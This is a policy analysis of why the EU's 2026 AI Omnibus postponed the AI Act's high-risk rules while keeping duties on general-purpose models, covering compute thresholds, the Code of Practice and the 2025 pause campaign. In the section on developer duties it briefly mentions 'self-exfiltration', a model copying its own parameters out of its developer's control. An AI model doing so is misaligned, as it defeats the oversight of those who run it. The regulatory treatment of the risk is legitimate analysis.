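# The EU's Simplification Drive and the Survival of the AI Act's Duties for General-Purpose Models

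## The duties on general-purpose models and how EU law is amended

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, adopted it in the spring of 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It binds companies anywhere in the world that offer AI on the EU market. During 2025, with much of the Act still to take effect, companies and several governments pressed the EU to pause it or cut it back. In July 2026 an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the "AI Omnibus", delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left in place the main duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks, and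 other companies can build them into their own products.

One explanation for the difference is that the model duties were hard to reopen because developers and foreign lawmakers already relied on them. Whether that is right depends partly on what the duties require, when they began to apply, and who has the power to change them.

### High-risk systems and systemic-risk models

People often confuse the Act's "high-risk" and "systemic risk" categories. "High-risk" applies to AI systems, which are finished products with an interface and a purpose, while "systemic risk" applies to AI models, the trained networks that developers put inside such products.

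The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a system qualifies if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU product laws already regulate. It also qualifies if its maker intends it for one of eight areas listed in an annex to the Act, such as education or the administration of justice. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

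A model poses systemic risk because of its capabilities, regardless of how its customers use it. The legal definition covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on the model. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists as examples chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large cyberattacks, escape from human control, and the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour.

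Both sets of rules can apply to one product. Suppose a firm in Lyon sells a recruitment tool that runs on a leading American model. The tool is a high-risk system, and the Lyon firm is responsible for it, mainly to national authorities. The model is a systemic-risk model, and its American developer is responsible for it to the Commission, through its AI Office. The 2026 postponement gave the Lyon firm more time to comply for the tool, but did not give the American developer more time for the model.

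The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those rules late in the negotiation, in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how poorly a model with no fixed purpose fitted that scheme. They put the rules in a separate chapter, Chapter V, with its own supervisor and starting date. As a result, a later legislator could rewrite or delay the high-risk rules without changing the model rules.

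### Classification and the compute threshold

Chapter V sorts models by size and capability. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps, such as multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

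Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. Because capability is hard to measure in advance, a model is presumed under Article 51(2) to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total.

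For a standard language model anyone can check this with a short formula that the Commission's guidelines also use:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training run. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that the 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes about two, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four.

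Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version. According to the database *Compute-intensive models*, Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is then

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

or nearly four times the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent, and a figure 30 per cent lower would still be well over the line. By contrast, one small language model in the guidelines, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10^22, about five hundred times less.

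The formula is rougher for other designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, where only some parts of the network process each token, Epoch AI counts only the active parts. The European Commission says developers must count not only the main training run but also fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic training data, including samples later discarded. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the developer distils a smaller one.

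A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies reserve computing power well ahead, they can learn this before training starts. The developer may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept good safeguards as a reason for exemption, because it considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks. It counts the safeguards towards meeting the duties.

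It is not entirely clear how the Act's definitions fit together. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class only if it has high-impact capabilities and also presents a systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. The Commission classifies models on capability alone and leaves developers to show that the risk is absent. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. Until it does, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is treated as part of the class unless its developer successfully argues otherwise.

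Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger, as its defenders admit. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, favoured it because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it against hardware use, and it identifies the companies with the most money. The study also reported that the link between training compute and capability was weakening, partly because some newer models gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question. The threshold does not count this computation, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out.

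Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also acknowledged a reason to lower it, which is that developers can reach a given level of ability with less compute as training methods improve.

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, which adjusts non-essential parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. Parliament or the Council can veto the change. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

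### What developers must do

Article 53 sets four basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that places the model on the market under its own name. The provider must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting notices from rights holders who opt their works out of text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content used for training, using the AI Office's template.

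Models released under a genuinely free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the public summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, so publishing the weights of a very large model does not exempt its developer from any duty in the chapter.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from developing, selling or using the model. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

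These provisions are short, and their effect depends mostly on how the European Commission interprets them. In its guidelines, the Commission says a model's life begins with the main training run, so the duty to assess risk starts long before release and lasts as long as the model is in use. It also counts theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, along with "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control.

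### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify which tests are adequate or how much risk is too much. Lawmakers left that to codes of practice, which industry and outside experts were to draw up under Article 56 with the AI Office's help. The deadline was 2 May 2025, but the Code appeared on 10 July, a little over three weeks before the duties began. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with contributions from nearly a thousand participants, including AI developers, academics and civil society organisations.

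It has three chapters. The Transparency chapter turns the documentation duties into a standard form and gives providers 14 days to answer certain requests from companies that build on their models. The Copyright chapter sets out what a copyright policy should contain, including steps against infringing output. Both chapters concern all general-purpose models.

The Safety and Security chapter is the longest and applies only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. A signatory writes a safety framework that explains how it will assess risks and at what point it will treat them as unacceptable. It then applies the framework in a report on each model. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company must test the model as people will use it,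 for example with tools attached, and independent evaluators take part in the assessment. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must restrict the model or withhold it, add safeguards and assess it again. The company chooses the acceptable level of risk, but it must fix the criteria beforehand, which makes them harder to relax just before a launch.

Signing the Code is voluntary and has modest legal effect. Until harmonised standards exist, a provider may rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate to demonstrate its compliance. Articles 53 and 55 reserve the "presumption of conformity", under which the regulator must take a company to be compliant until someone shows otherwise, for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's guidelines draw the same distinction. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore go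 further than the Act when they write that compliance with the Code brings this presumption.

Signing the Code mostly gives a company an easier relationship with the regulator. The Commission focuses on whether a signatory follows the Code, and may count its commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign must explain its own methods, for instance by comparing them with the Code measure by measure, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers signed. A signatory can opt out of individual chapters, but it then loses the benefit of signing for the duties they cover. It may also withdraw from the Code entirely at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, but it would still have to comply with Article 55 and prove its compliance in some other way.

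Under Article 56, the Commission can also give a code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, a measure it adopts under the control of a committee of member states. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, it could have used an implementing act to set common rules for all providers.

### The original timetable

The Act's duties started in stages. Article 113, as enacted in 2024, set most of the dates, and Article 111(3) gave extra time for models already on the market.

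| Date | What was to apply under the 2024 text |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers; most high-risk duties |
| 2 August 2027 | End of the grace period for models on the market before 2 August 2025; high-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

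The duties on general-purpose models were the last rules added to the Act, but they were among the first to apply. *Early application of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) traces the early date to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, where lawmakers justified it by how fast the technology was advancing and spreading.

For a year, though, the duties carried no penalty. The Commission had to wait until 2 August 2026 before it could demand information under the Act, evaluate models itself, order safeguards or a recall, or fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It insisted in its guidelines that the duties were binding throughout that year, but the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

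When the Commission proposed its amendments in November 2025, providers of new general-purpose models had been under their duties for three months, while the duties on makers of high-risk systems were still more than eight months away. Delaying the high-risk duties meant moving a future date, but delaying those on model providers would have meant suspending law that already applied, although the Commission could not yet enforce it.

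### How the EU amends a regulation

To change or delete an article such as Article 55, the EU has to pass a new law. Only the Commission can propose one, though Parliament and the Council may ask it to. Parliament then decides on its amendments by majority vote, and the Council normally decides on its own by a qualified majority, which requires 55 per cent of the member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population. Negotiators for the three institutions work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and both Parliament and the Council must adopt it. The Commission keeps some influence over the outcome because it can withdraw its proposal before they act, and the Council generally needs unanimity to amend it against the Commission's wishes. The AI Omnibus took a little over seven months to complete this process. Gardhouse and colleagues give 16 June 2026 as the date of Parliament's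 adoption and 29 June as the Council's.

Anyone who wanted the systemic-risk duties cut in 2025 could therefore try to get the cut into the Commission's proposal. If that failed, they needed Parliament or the Council to add it by amendment and the other institution to accept it in the trilogues.

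## The lock-in explanation, its rivals and what each predicts

The idea that a law can become "locked in" comes from political science, where it is usually called path dependence. Many writers use that term loosely, to mean that earlier events affect later ones. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) reserves it for processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because switching to a once-feasible alternative keeps getting harder. Economists call this increasing returns.

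Pierson illustrates lock-in with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, returns it along with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The final mix could be almost anything, but the early draws largely determine it. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, one more barely changes the proportions.

The economist Brian Arthur, whose work Pierson builds on, found four conditions that produce increasing returns in technology: high set-up costs, learning through use, gains from doing what others do, and a wish to back the option that seems likely to win. Each has a plausible counterpart in the duties on general-purpose models. A developer needs a safety framework and people who can run evaluations before it can comply, and those people improve with practice. Outside evaluators can serve several developers more cheaply if all of them follow the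 same Code of Practice. A company that expects the rules to last will prepare for them early.

Pierson's political examples, such as party systems and large voluntary associations, took decades to form. Developers, however, had the final Code for about four months before the Commission proposed its amendments and eleven months before Parliament adopted them. If increasing returns protected the duties, much of the investment must have begun earlier, in anticipation of the law or for other reasons.

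Pierson also describes a simpler source of stability. Political decision rules make most laws hard to change, whether or not anyone has invested in them. This cannot explain why the EU delayed the high-risk rules but kept the model duties, since both went through the same procedure. But it means the model duties would stay in place unless someone acted against them, so their survival alone is weak evidence of lock-in.

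### The Brussels effect

The international half of the argument draws on the work of the law professor Anu Bradford. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argues that EU rules become entrenched in foreign markets and laws without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the article, sets out five conditions for this to happen. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. It must regulate something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as sales to consumers. Finally, companies must find it impractical or too expensive to follow different standards in different places.

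When these conditions hold, companies apply the EU rule worldwide, which Bradford calls the de facto Brussels effect. Dow Chemical, for example, announced that all its production would comply with EU chemicals law, wherever it sold the product. Companies that have adjusted may then lobby their own governments for the same rule, so that competitors at home bear the cost too. If those governments adopt it, the result is a de jure Brussels effect. Where companies can easily vary their conduct by country, as with minimum wages, they follow the EU rule only in Europe.

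The duties on models fall on both sides of that line. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it in Europe has also tested the model it sells in Texas. But it can easily confine its reporting to the EU's AI Office, and it can release a model later in Europe than elsewhere. Evaluation and security practices should therefore spread beyond the EU more readily than reporting.

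Bradford's theory explains why EU rules spread, not why the EU keeps them. Bradford describes foreign companies as following EU rules reluctantly, often preferring a different rule, and expects any limits on the EU's regulatory power to come from within the EU. Bradford comes closest to lock-in by observing that the EU can point to a rule's spread abroad to win over reluctant groups at home, because the spread reduces European companies' competitive disadvantage. The lock-in explanation needs a stronger effect, in which foreign companies and laws make the EU less likely to amend its own rules.

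### Two forms of lock-in

One version of the lock-in claim is that developers had already sunk costs into compliance. Pierson considers the term "sunk costs" unfortunate, because economists use it for money that is gone and should not affect the next decision. In path dependence, past investment matters because it continues to bring benefits, while switching would require new spending. If the EU deletes Article 55, a developer that has written a safety framework cannot recover what it spent, but it could save the cost of evaluating and reporting on future models, unless it meant to do that work anyway. Evidence that developers are continuing these practices is therefore more useful for testing the lock-in explanation than evidence of past spending.

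It also matters whether the framework or the duties came first. If a developer had adopted its framework before the EU wrote the duties, it would have little to gain from repeal, but the law would have followed the company's practice. This is a weaker claim than saying that developers built their frameworks around the law.

The available counts of companies that mention the AI Act do not settle this. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation sample of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that mentioned the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. A mention does not show that a company spent anything, and the count covers the whole Act, including the high-risk rules that the EU delayed.

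The other version of the lock-in explanation is that the EU's duties survived because other jurisdictions had adopted matching laws. Those laws could reduce what developers gain from repeal, since a developer that must publish a safety framework under California's SB 53 saves less if the EU stops requiring one. European lawmakers might also hesitate to drop a rule that other jurisdictions were adopting.

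Researchers disagreed about how far the Act would spread. Siegmann and Anderljung, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), expected parts of it to have both de facto and de jure effects, but they were writing about the proposal, before lawmakers added the model rules. Crum was more doubtful in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), arguing that AI's risks are less well understood than those of earlier digital technologies and that the Act leaves much of its content open, so governments are more likely to learn from one another than to copy the EU. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, although Peru had already passed laws similar to the EU's.

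CEPA was looking for laws that resemble the AI Act as a whole, but lock-in of the systemic-risk duties requires much less similarity. A short foreign law that covers only the largest developers could reduce what those developers would gain from repeal of the duties, even if the legislators who passed it rejected the rest of the EU's approach.

### Four rival explanations

The simplest alternative to lock-in is that the model duties already applied and companies had a usable code for meeting them. The European Commission described these duties as "already applicable" in its proposal. The AI Omnibus delayed the rules for the listed high-risk areas to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the high-risk delay to harmonised standards that the Commission had requested in 2023 and that were still not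 ready. Model developers did not face the same gap, because they had the Code.

Like lock-in, this explanation depends on timing, but under it lawmakers might leave a working rule alone even if no company had spent money complying with it. The Commission did not leave every working rule alone, though. According to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*, it also proposed to reduce employers' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, a duty that had applied since February 2025.

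Another possibility is that the duties affected few companies, most of them foreign, while European industry cared about other rules. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a September 2025 essay on the blog Silicon Continent, counts 40 large foundation models from American companies in the previous year, 15 from China and three from the EU. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) is a paper by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE. Its requests included moving the AI requirements for machinery and radio equipment into sectoral law and a firmer exemption for systems already in use, which have little to do with Article 55. European companies that build on other companies' models even benefit from some of the model duties, since Article 53 entitles them to information from the developer.

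However, a small group of foreign companies can still be powerful. Small groups can organise more easily than large ones, and American developers had their government's support. Crum reports that American pressure, together with similar signals from European companies and politicians, led the Commission to consider pausing the Act. This explanation therefore accounts better for a lack of European demand than for any silence from the developers.

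The Commission also had its own reasons to keep the duties. Bradford notes that the EU's budget is only about 1 per cent of its GDP, so regulation is the Commission's main means of influence. Officials who supervise the world's leading AI developers would be reluctant to give up that role. SCL reports that the Omnibus proposal would expand the AI Office's powers to include supervising AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. Pierson treats using authority to gain more of it as a separate source of path dependence. This could entrench the duties without any investment by developers.

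Silicon Continent makes a related argument, that the legislators and civil servants who fought over the Act would have to admit error to dismantle it. But that applies equally to the high-risk rules, which the Commission proposed to delay two months later, so it cannot explain why those rules and the duties for general-purpose models fared differently. The Commission's direct control over model supervision might explain the difference.

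Concern about advanced AI could also have helped the duties survive. In 2023, while the model rules were under negotiation, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned that AI might lead to human extinction. If that concern grew again as models improved in 2025 and 2026, politicians would have found it hard to defend removing duties from the most capable models. Such concern would protect Article 55 more than the copyright and documentation duties in Article 53.

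Finally, the duties may have been too light to be worth fighting. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that even Parliament's version, the strictest then under negotiation, would cost 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 floating-point operations. The estimate predates the final Act and the Code, and the organisation used it to argue for stricter rules. A developer may also care less about compliance spending than about losing time to a competitor, and under the Code it may have to withhold a model whose risks are unacceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would make leading companies' practices safer, which would make the duties more than a formality.

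### A developer's incentive to seek repeal

An example with invented numbers shows how lock-in could affect a developer's lobbying. Its expected gain from seeking repeal is

p(c − s) − l

Here c is what the duties cost the developer, s is the part of that cost it would bear even without the duties, p is how much its lobbying would raise the chance of repeal, and l is what the lobbying costs. Suppose c is €10 million, p is 0.2 and l is €1 million.

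If the developer would do none of the work without the law, s is 0 and the gain from lobbying is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, or €1 million. If it would spend €8 million anyway, because of its own policies or a foreign law, the gain is 0.2 × 2 − 1 = −0.6, a loss of €600,000. Lobbying breaks even when s is €5 million.

Other explanations can also account for a developer not lobbying for repeal. If the duties cost only €2 million and repeal would save the developer all of it, the result is again −0.6. If repeal would save the full €10 million but the Commission is so determined to keep the duties that lobbying adds only 0.05 to the chance of repeal, the result is −0.5. A developer might also stay quiet in the hope that others will pay for the campaign, since repeal would benefit them all. Interpreting lobbying records therefore requires evidence of what the duties cost and what developers would have done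 without them.

The formula also implies indifference to repeal rather than defence of the rule. The developer with an s of €8 million has no reason to pay for a repeal campaign, but it would still save €2 million if somebody else secured repeal, so it has no reason to oppose the campaign.

To defend the duties actively, the company would need a benefit from them, b, larger than the cost it could still save. If lobbying could reduce the chance of repeal by the same 0.2, defence would pay only when 0.2 × (b − 2) is greater than 1, so b must be more than €7 million. That benefit might come from the costs the duties impose on less prepared competitors, from having one EU rule instead of many national ones, or from customers' trust, which Crum argues AI companies cannot secure by themselves.

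If a developer spoke up for the duties or lobbied against cuts, that would be better evidence of an interest in keeping them than silence. Meta's request for deletion shows that at least one large developer was not indifferent.

### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations could be true at once. One way to separate them is to look at developers that had done little to prepare, which should have fought the duties if lock-in kept others quiet, but not if the duties were simply cheap to comply with. The table lists what else we would expect to find if each explanation were the main one.

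| Explanation | Timing | Company demands | Which provisions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers had sunk costs in compliance | Developers build their compliance systems before the November 2025 proposal | Those that have built most ask for least | Duties that match existing practice stay; duties that still require extra work are at risk |
| Other jurisdictions had matching laws | Those laws pass before the EU decides | Developers ask the EU to align its rules with foreign ones more than to delete them | Duties with a foreign counterpart stay; duties found only in EU law are at risk |
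| The duties already applied and had a usable code | Start dates decide the outcome; a proposal before August 2025 might have delayed the model duties too | Requests for delay focus on rules without standards | Rules that have not started or lack standards move, whoever has invested in them |
| The companies were few and mostly foreign | Start dates and earlier investment make little difference | European associations focus on other rules; model developers find few allies | Rules that burden many European companies change |
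| The Commission wanted to keep its powers, and concern was rising | Support for the duties grows as enforcement approaches and models improve | Developers may press for cuts, but the Commission refuses | Rules that the AI Office enforces stay or expand, especially those on severe risks |
| The duties were too light to fight | Developers put up little resistance at any stage, including in 2023 | Even unprepared developers ask for little | Expensive rules change and cheap ones stay |

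## Public calls for a pause in 2025 and the Commission's answers

The 2025 campaign against EU digital rules drew on a report by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former Italian prime minister. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked him in September 2023 to study the future of European competitiveness, and he delivered the report a year later. According to the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness*, the report became the basis of the "competitiveness compass", the five-year plan that the Commission presented in January 2025.

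Draghi blamed part of Europe's weakness on regulation. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes that he complained in his report about unclear overlaps between the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, he also criticised laws that dictate business practices in advance to avert possible harm. His example was the AI Act's systemic-risk rules, which place additional requirements on general-purpose models above a certain level of computing power, "a threshold which some state-of-the-art models already exceed". The rules on the largest models were therefore a target from the beginning, so their survival cannot be explained by critics having overlooked them.

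The Commission responded to the diagnosis on 11 February 2025 by announcing a series of "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws at once. On 20 March the European Council, where the heads of state and government meet, called for cutting the cost of administrative burdens by at least 25 per cent, and by at least 35 per cent for small and medium-sized companies. The Council of the European Union's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025) puts the possible savings at €37.5 billion. The Commission aims to reach both targets by the end of 2029.

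Targets of this kind favour changes that help many companies a little. Only a few developers have systemic-risk models, so repealing Article 55 would barely change an economy-wide total and would do nothing for the separate target for small companies. The high-risk rules apply to any business that builds or uses AI for hiring, lending or education, so an official looking for savings to report had more reason to start with them.

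### Which governments asked for a pause

Poland, which held the rotating presidency of the Council in the first half of 2025, brought the idea of a pause to the other governments. It had consulted industry, including at a round table with European and American trade associations on 10 April, and circulated the results on 2 June. One idea was to postpone digital laws whose compliance tools, such as standards, were not available, using the "stop-the-clock" method that the EU had just applied to its sustainability laws. The AI Act was one of the two examples given of such laws.

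The Polish paper's more specific ideas for the AI Act were easier conformity assessments, exemptions for small companies and guidance on the overlap with the GDPR. None concerned the systemic-risk duties. This fits the view that European industry cared more about other rules. But the presidency gave priority to ideas that several groups had raised, so it could easily have left out a demand from two or three model developers.

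Ministers discussed the paper in Luxembourg on 6 June. The Polish secretary of state for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, argued for postponing certain parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. The Czech deputy minister of industry and trade, Jan Kavalírek, went further and proposed a two-year delay for every part of the Act not yet in place, Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. That included the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to start eight weeks later. Spain's digital minister, Oscar López Águeda, supported simplification but not a pause: "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks."

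Most of the other governments said nothing about a pause. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries asked for their wish-list for 'simplification' of digital rules*, explains that they had not had time to settle a position, so their silence is not evidence that they supported the existing dates.

Sweden's request changed with the audience. On 23 June, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the Swedish parliament's EU committee that it was confusing for the AI Act to take effect without common standards (Riksdagen, 2025). In that opening statement, he warned that new products might not reach the European market and promised to raise the matter at that week's summit, but he did not ask for a pause. Two days later, his office confirmed to Privacy Daily that he would raise the idea of a pause, making him the first head of government to do so (*Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying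 Measure*, 2025). After the summit, the minister reporting back to the committee said only that Kristersson had brought up the AI rules and the need for common standards (Riksdagen, *Uppteckningar vid EU-nämndens sammanträden*, 2025).

Kristersson then wrote to von der Leyen in July to request a grace period for the AI Act. The letter became public in September, when MLex obtained it and reported on it in *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025). The argument about missing standards applies mainly to high-risk systems, since model developers were to rely on a code of practice. But the request for a grace period, as MLex summarises it, was not limited to high-risk systems.

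Denmark took over the presidency from Poland on 1 July. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, describes the Danish prime minister's opening message as a call for rearmament, support for Ukraine and action on migration, with lighter burdens on business further down the list. Armangau, in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, reported on 19 November that France and Germany had welcomed the provisions of the Commission's plan, but quoted neither government. The clearest government request to delay the model duties thus came from Czechia, while Poland's request would have covered them only if the tools for complying were late.

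### The July letter and the refusal

In early July the Code of Practice was two months overdue, and the duties for general-purpose models were due to apply in a month. On 1 July a group of European founders, executives and investors asked the EU to pause the Act until the law was clear. According to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025), they pointed to the missing Code and cited Kristersson.

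A more prominent letter to von der Leyen and three other commissioners followed on 3 July. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, organised it. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* listed 50 signatory organisations, and the coalition's own list later grew to 58. They included Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Siemens Energy and TotalEnergies. Most of them buy AI or build it into products. Two model developers also signed, the French language-model company Mistral and the German image-generator company Black Forest Labs. None of the large American developers signed.

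The signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" before key obligations took effect, including the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and the duties on general-purpose models due in August 2025. They wanted to use the time to simplify both sets of rules. The request counts against the explanation that European industry had no interest in the model duties, because dozens of European companies signed it, including the EU's best-known model developer.

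But the signatories said they included the models because the Code "has yet to be released", and the Commission published it a week later. The letter does not show whether Airbus or Lufthansa still wanted the model duties delayed after that. For a manufacturer, this part of the request may have been a courtesy to Mistral. The missing high-risk standards remained a problem for many of the signatories.

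The Commission answered on 4 July, when its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that there was no clock-stop, no grace period and no pause. Foo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*, quotes him explaining that "we have legal deadlines established in a legal text" and then listing them: February for the provisions that already applied, August 2025 for the model duties and August 2026 for the high-risk duties.

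In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), academics, experts and civil society groups rejected any delay. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told a conference held by the privacy association IAPP that a delay was acceptable but that the law could lose momentum if it was a long one.

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August, as the 2024 text required.

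### From "no pause" to a postponement

On 19 November the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. It had never ruled out changing the law later, so the proposal was not necessarily a reversal, even though Regnier's three denials make it look like one.

The Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, had told ministers at the June meeting in Luxembourg that, if the standards and guidelines came late, the EU "should not rule out postponing" parts of the Act. At a press conference that month, quoted in Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act facing an uncertain future* (2025), Virkkunen said there was no plan to change "the main structure of our legislation". In early July, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), Virkkunen told Politico that the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay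 the high-risk rules, depending largely on the standards.

When Regnier spoke, the Commission was already considering delaying the high-risk rules. Another spokesperson said that "all options remain open" for the omnibus. The headline of Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reflected this, reporting that the Commission had refused a "generalised" grace period "at this stage".

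The Code was published on 10 July, and most of the leading developers signed it, but the high-risk standards were not ready. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that by early 2026 only one of the seven main standards, on quality management, had completed its public consultation. The other six were still confidential working drafts. The standards bodies hoped to finish by the last quarter of 2026, after the high-risk duties were originally supposed to start.

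Many national governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would supervise high-risk systems, and without those authorities the bodies that check such products could not be approved. Finansdepartementet's *Omnibus VII; regelförenklingar på det digitala området* (2025), a Swedish government memorandum, lists the missing authorities and standards as the problems the Commission had identified. Neither problem affected model developers, who answer to the Commission's AI Office.

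On 16 September, Draghi told a Commission conference marking a year since his report that Europe was in "an even more difficult situation", according to Agence Europe's *Mario Draghi reiterates his call for acceleration of investment and simplification*. In 2024 he had singled out the AI Act's compute threshold for criticism. He now credited the Code with clarifying what developers had to do, and called for a pause only in the Act's high-risk stage. The Commission proposed roughly the same thing two months later.

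### American pressure

The US government objected to European technology regulation throughout the year. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned the AI Action Summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Pinsent Masons lists American demands that the EU do more to support innovation as one of the pressures behind the simplification package, which fits Crum's account of why the Commission considered a pause.

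Washington may have helped to open the Act to revision, but the result did not follow American interests closely. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which affect companies of every nationality, including thousands of European ones, but kept the model duties, which fall mostly on American developers.

The pressure may even have made the model duties harder to cut. According to Roccia, the Commission was defending its digital rulebook as non-negotiable while a trade war loomed, but also admitting that the rulebook was too complicated. It could present a delay for European manufacturers as simplification, whereas dropping duties on OpenAI, Google and Meta would have looked like a concession to Washington. This is an inference, since no commissioner gave it as a reason, but it would explain why the same pressure affected the two sets of rules differently.

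### Whether "legal deadlines" explain the difference

Regnier's reason was legally correct, since only an amending law could move the dates. But the same article of the Act set the dates for both the model duties and the high-risk duties, and Regnier mentioned both in the same answer. His reason applied equally to both, so it cannot explain why the Commission later moved only one set of dates.

The argument is stronger when it rests on the time available. On 4 July the model duties were 29 days away. That spring, the sustainability postponement had taken about seven weeks from proposal to adoption, though it was a very short text that Parliament and the Council treated as urgent. Even at that speed, a proposal made in answer to the letter would have come too late to change the duties' starting date. A proposal made at the time of the Luxembourg meeting, 57 days before the deadline, might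 just have been adopted in time.

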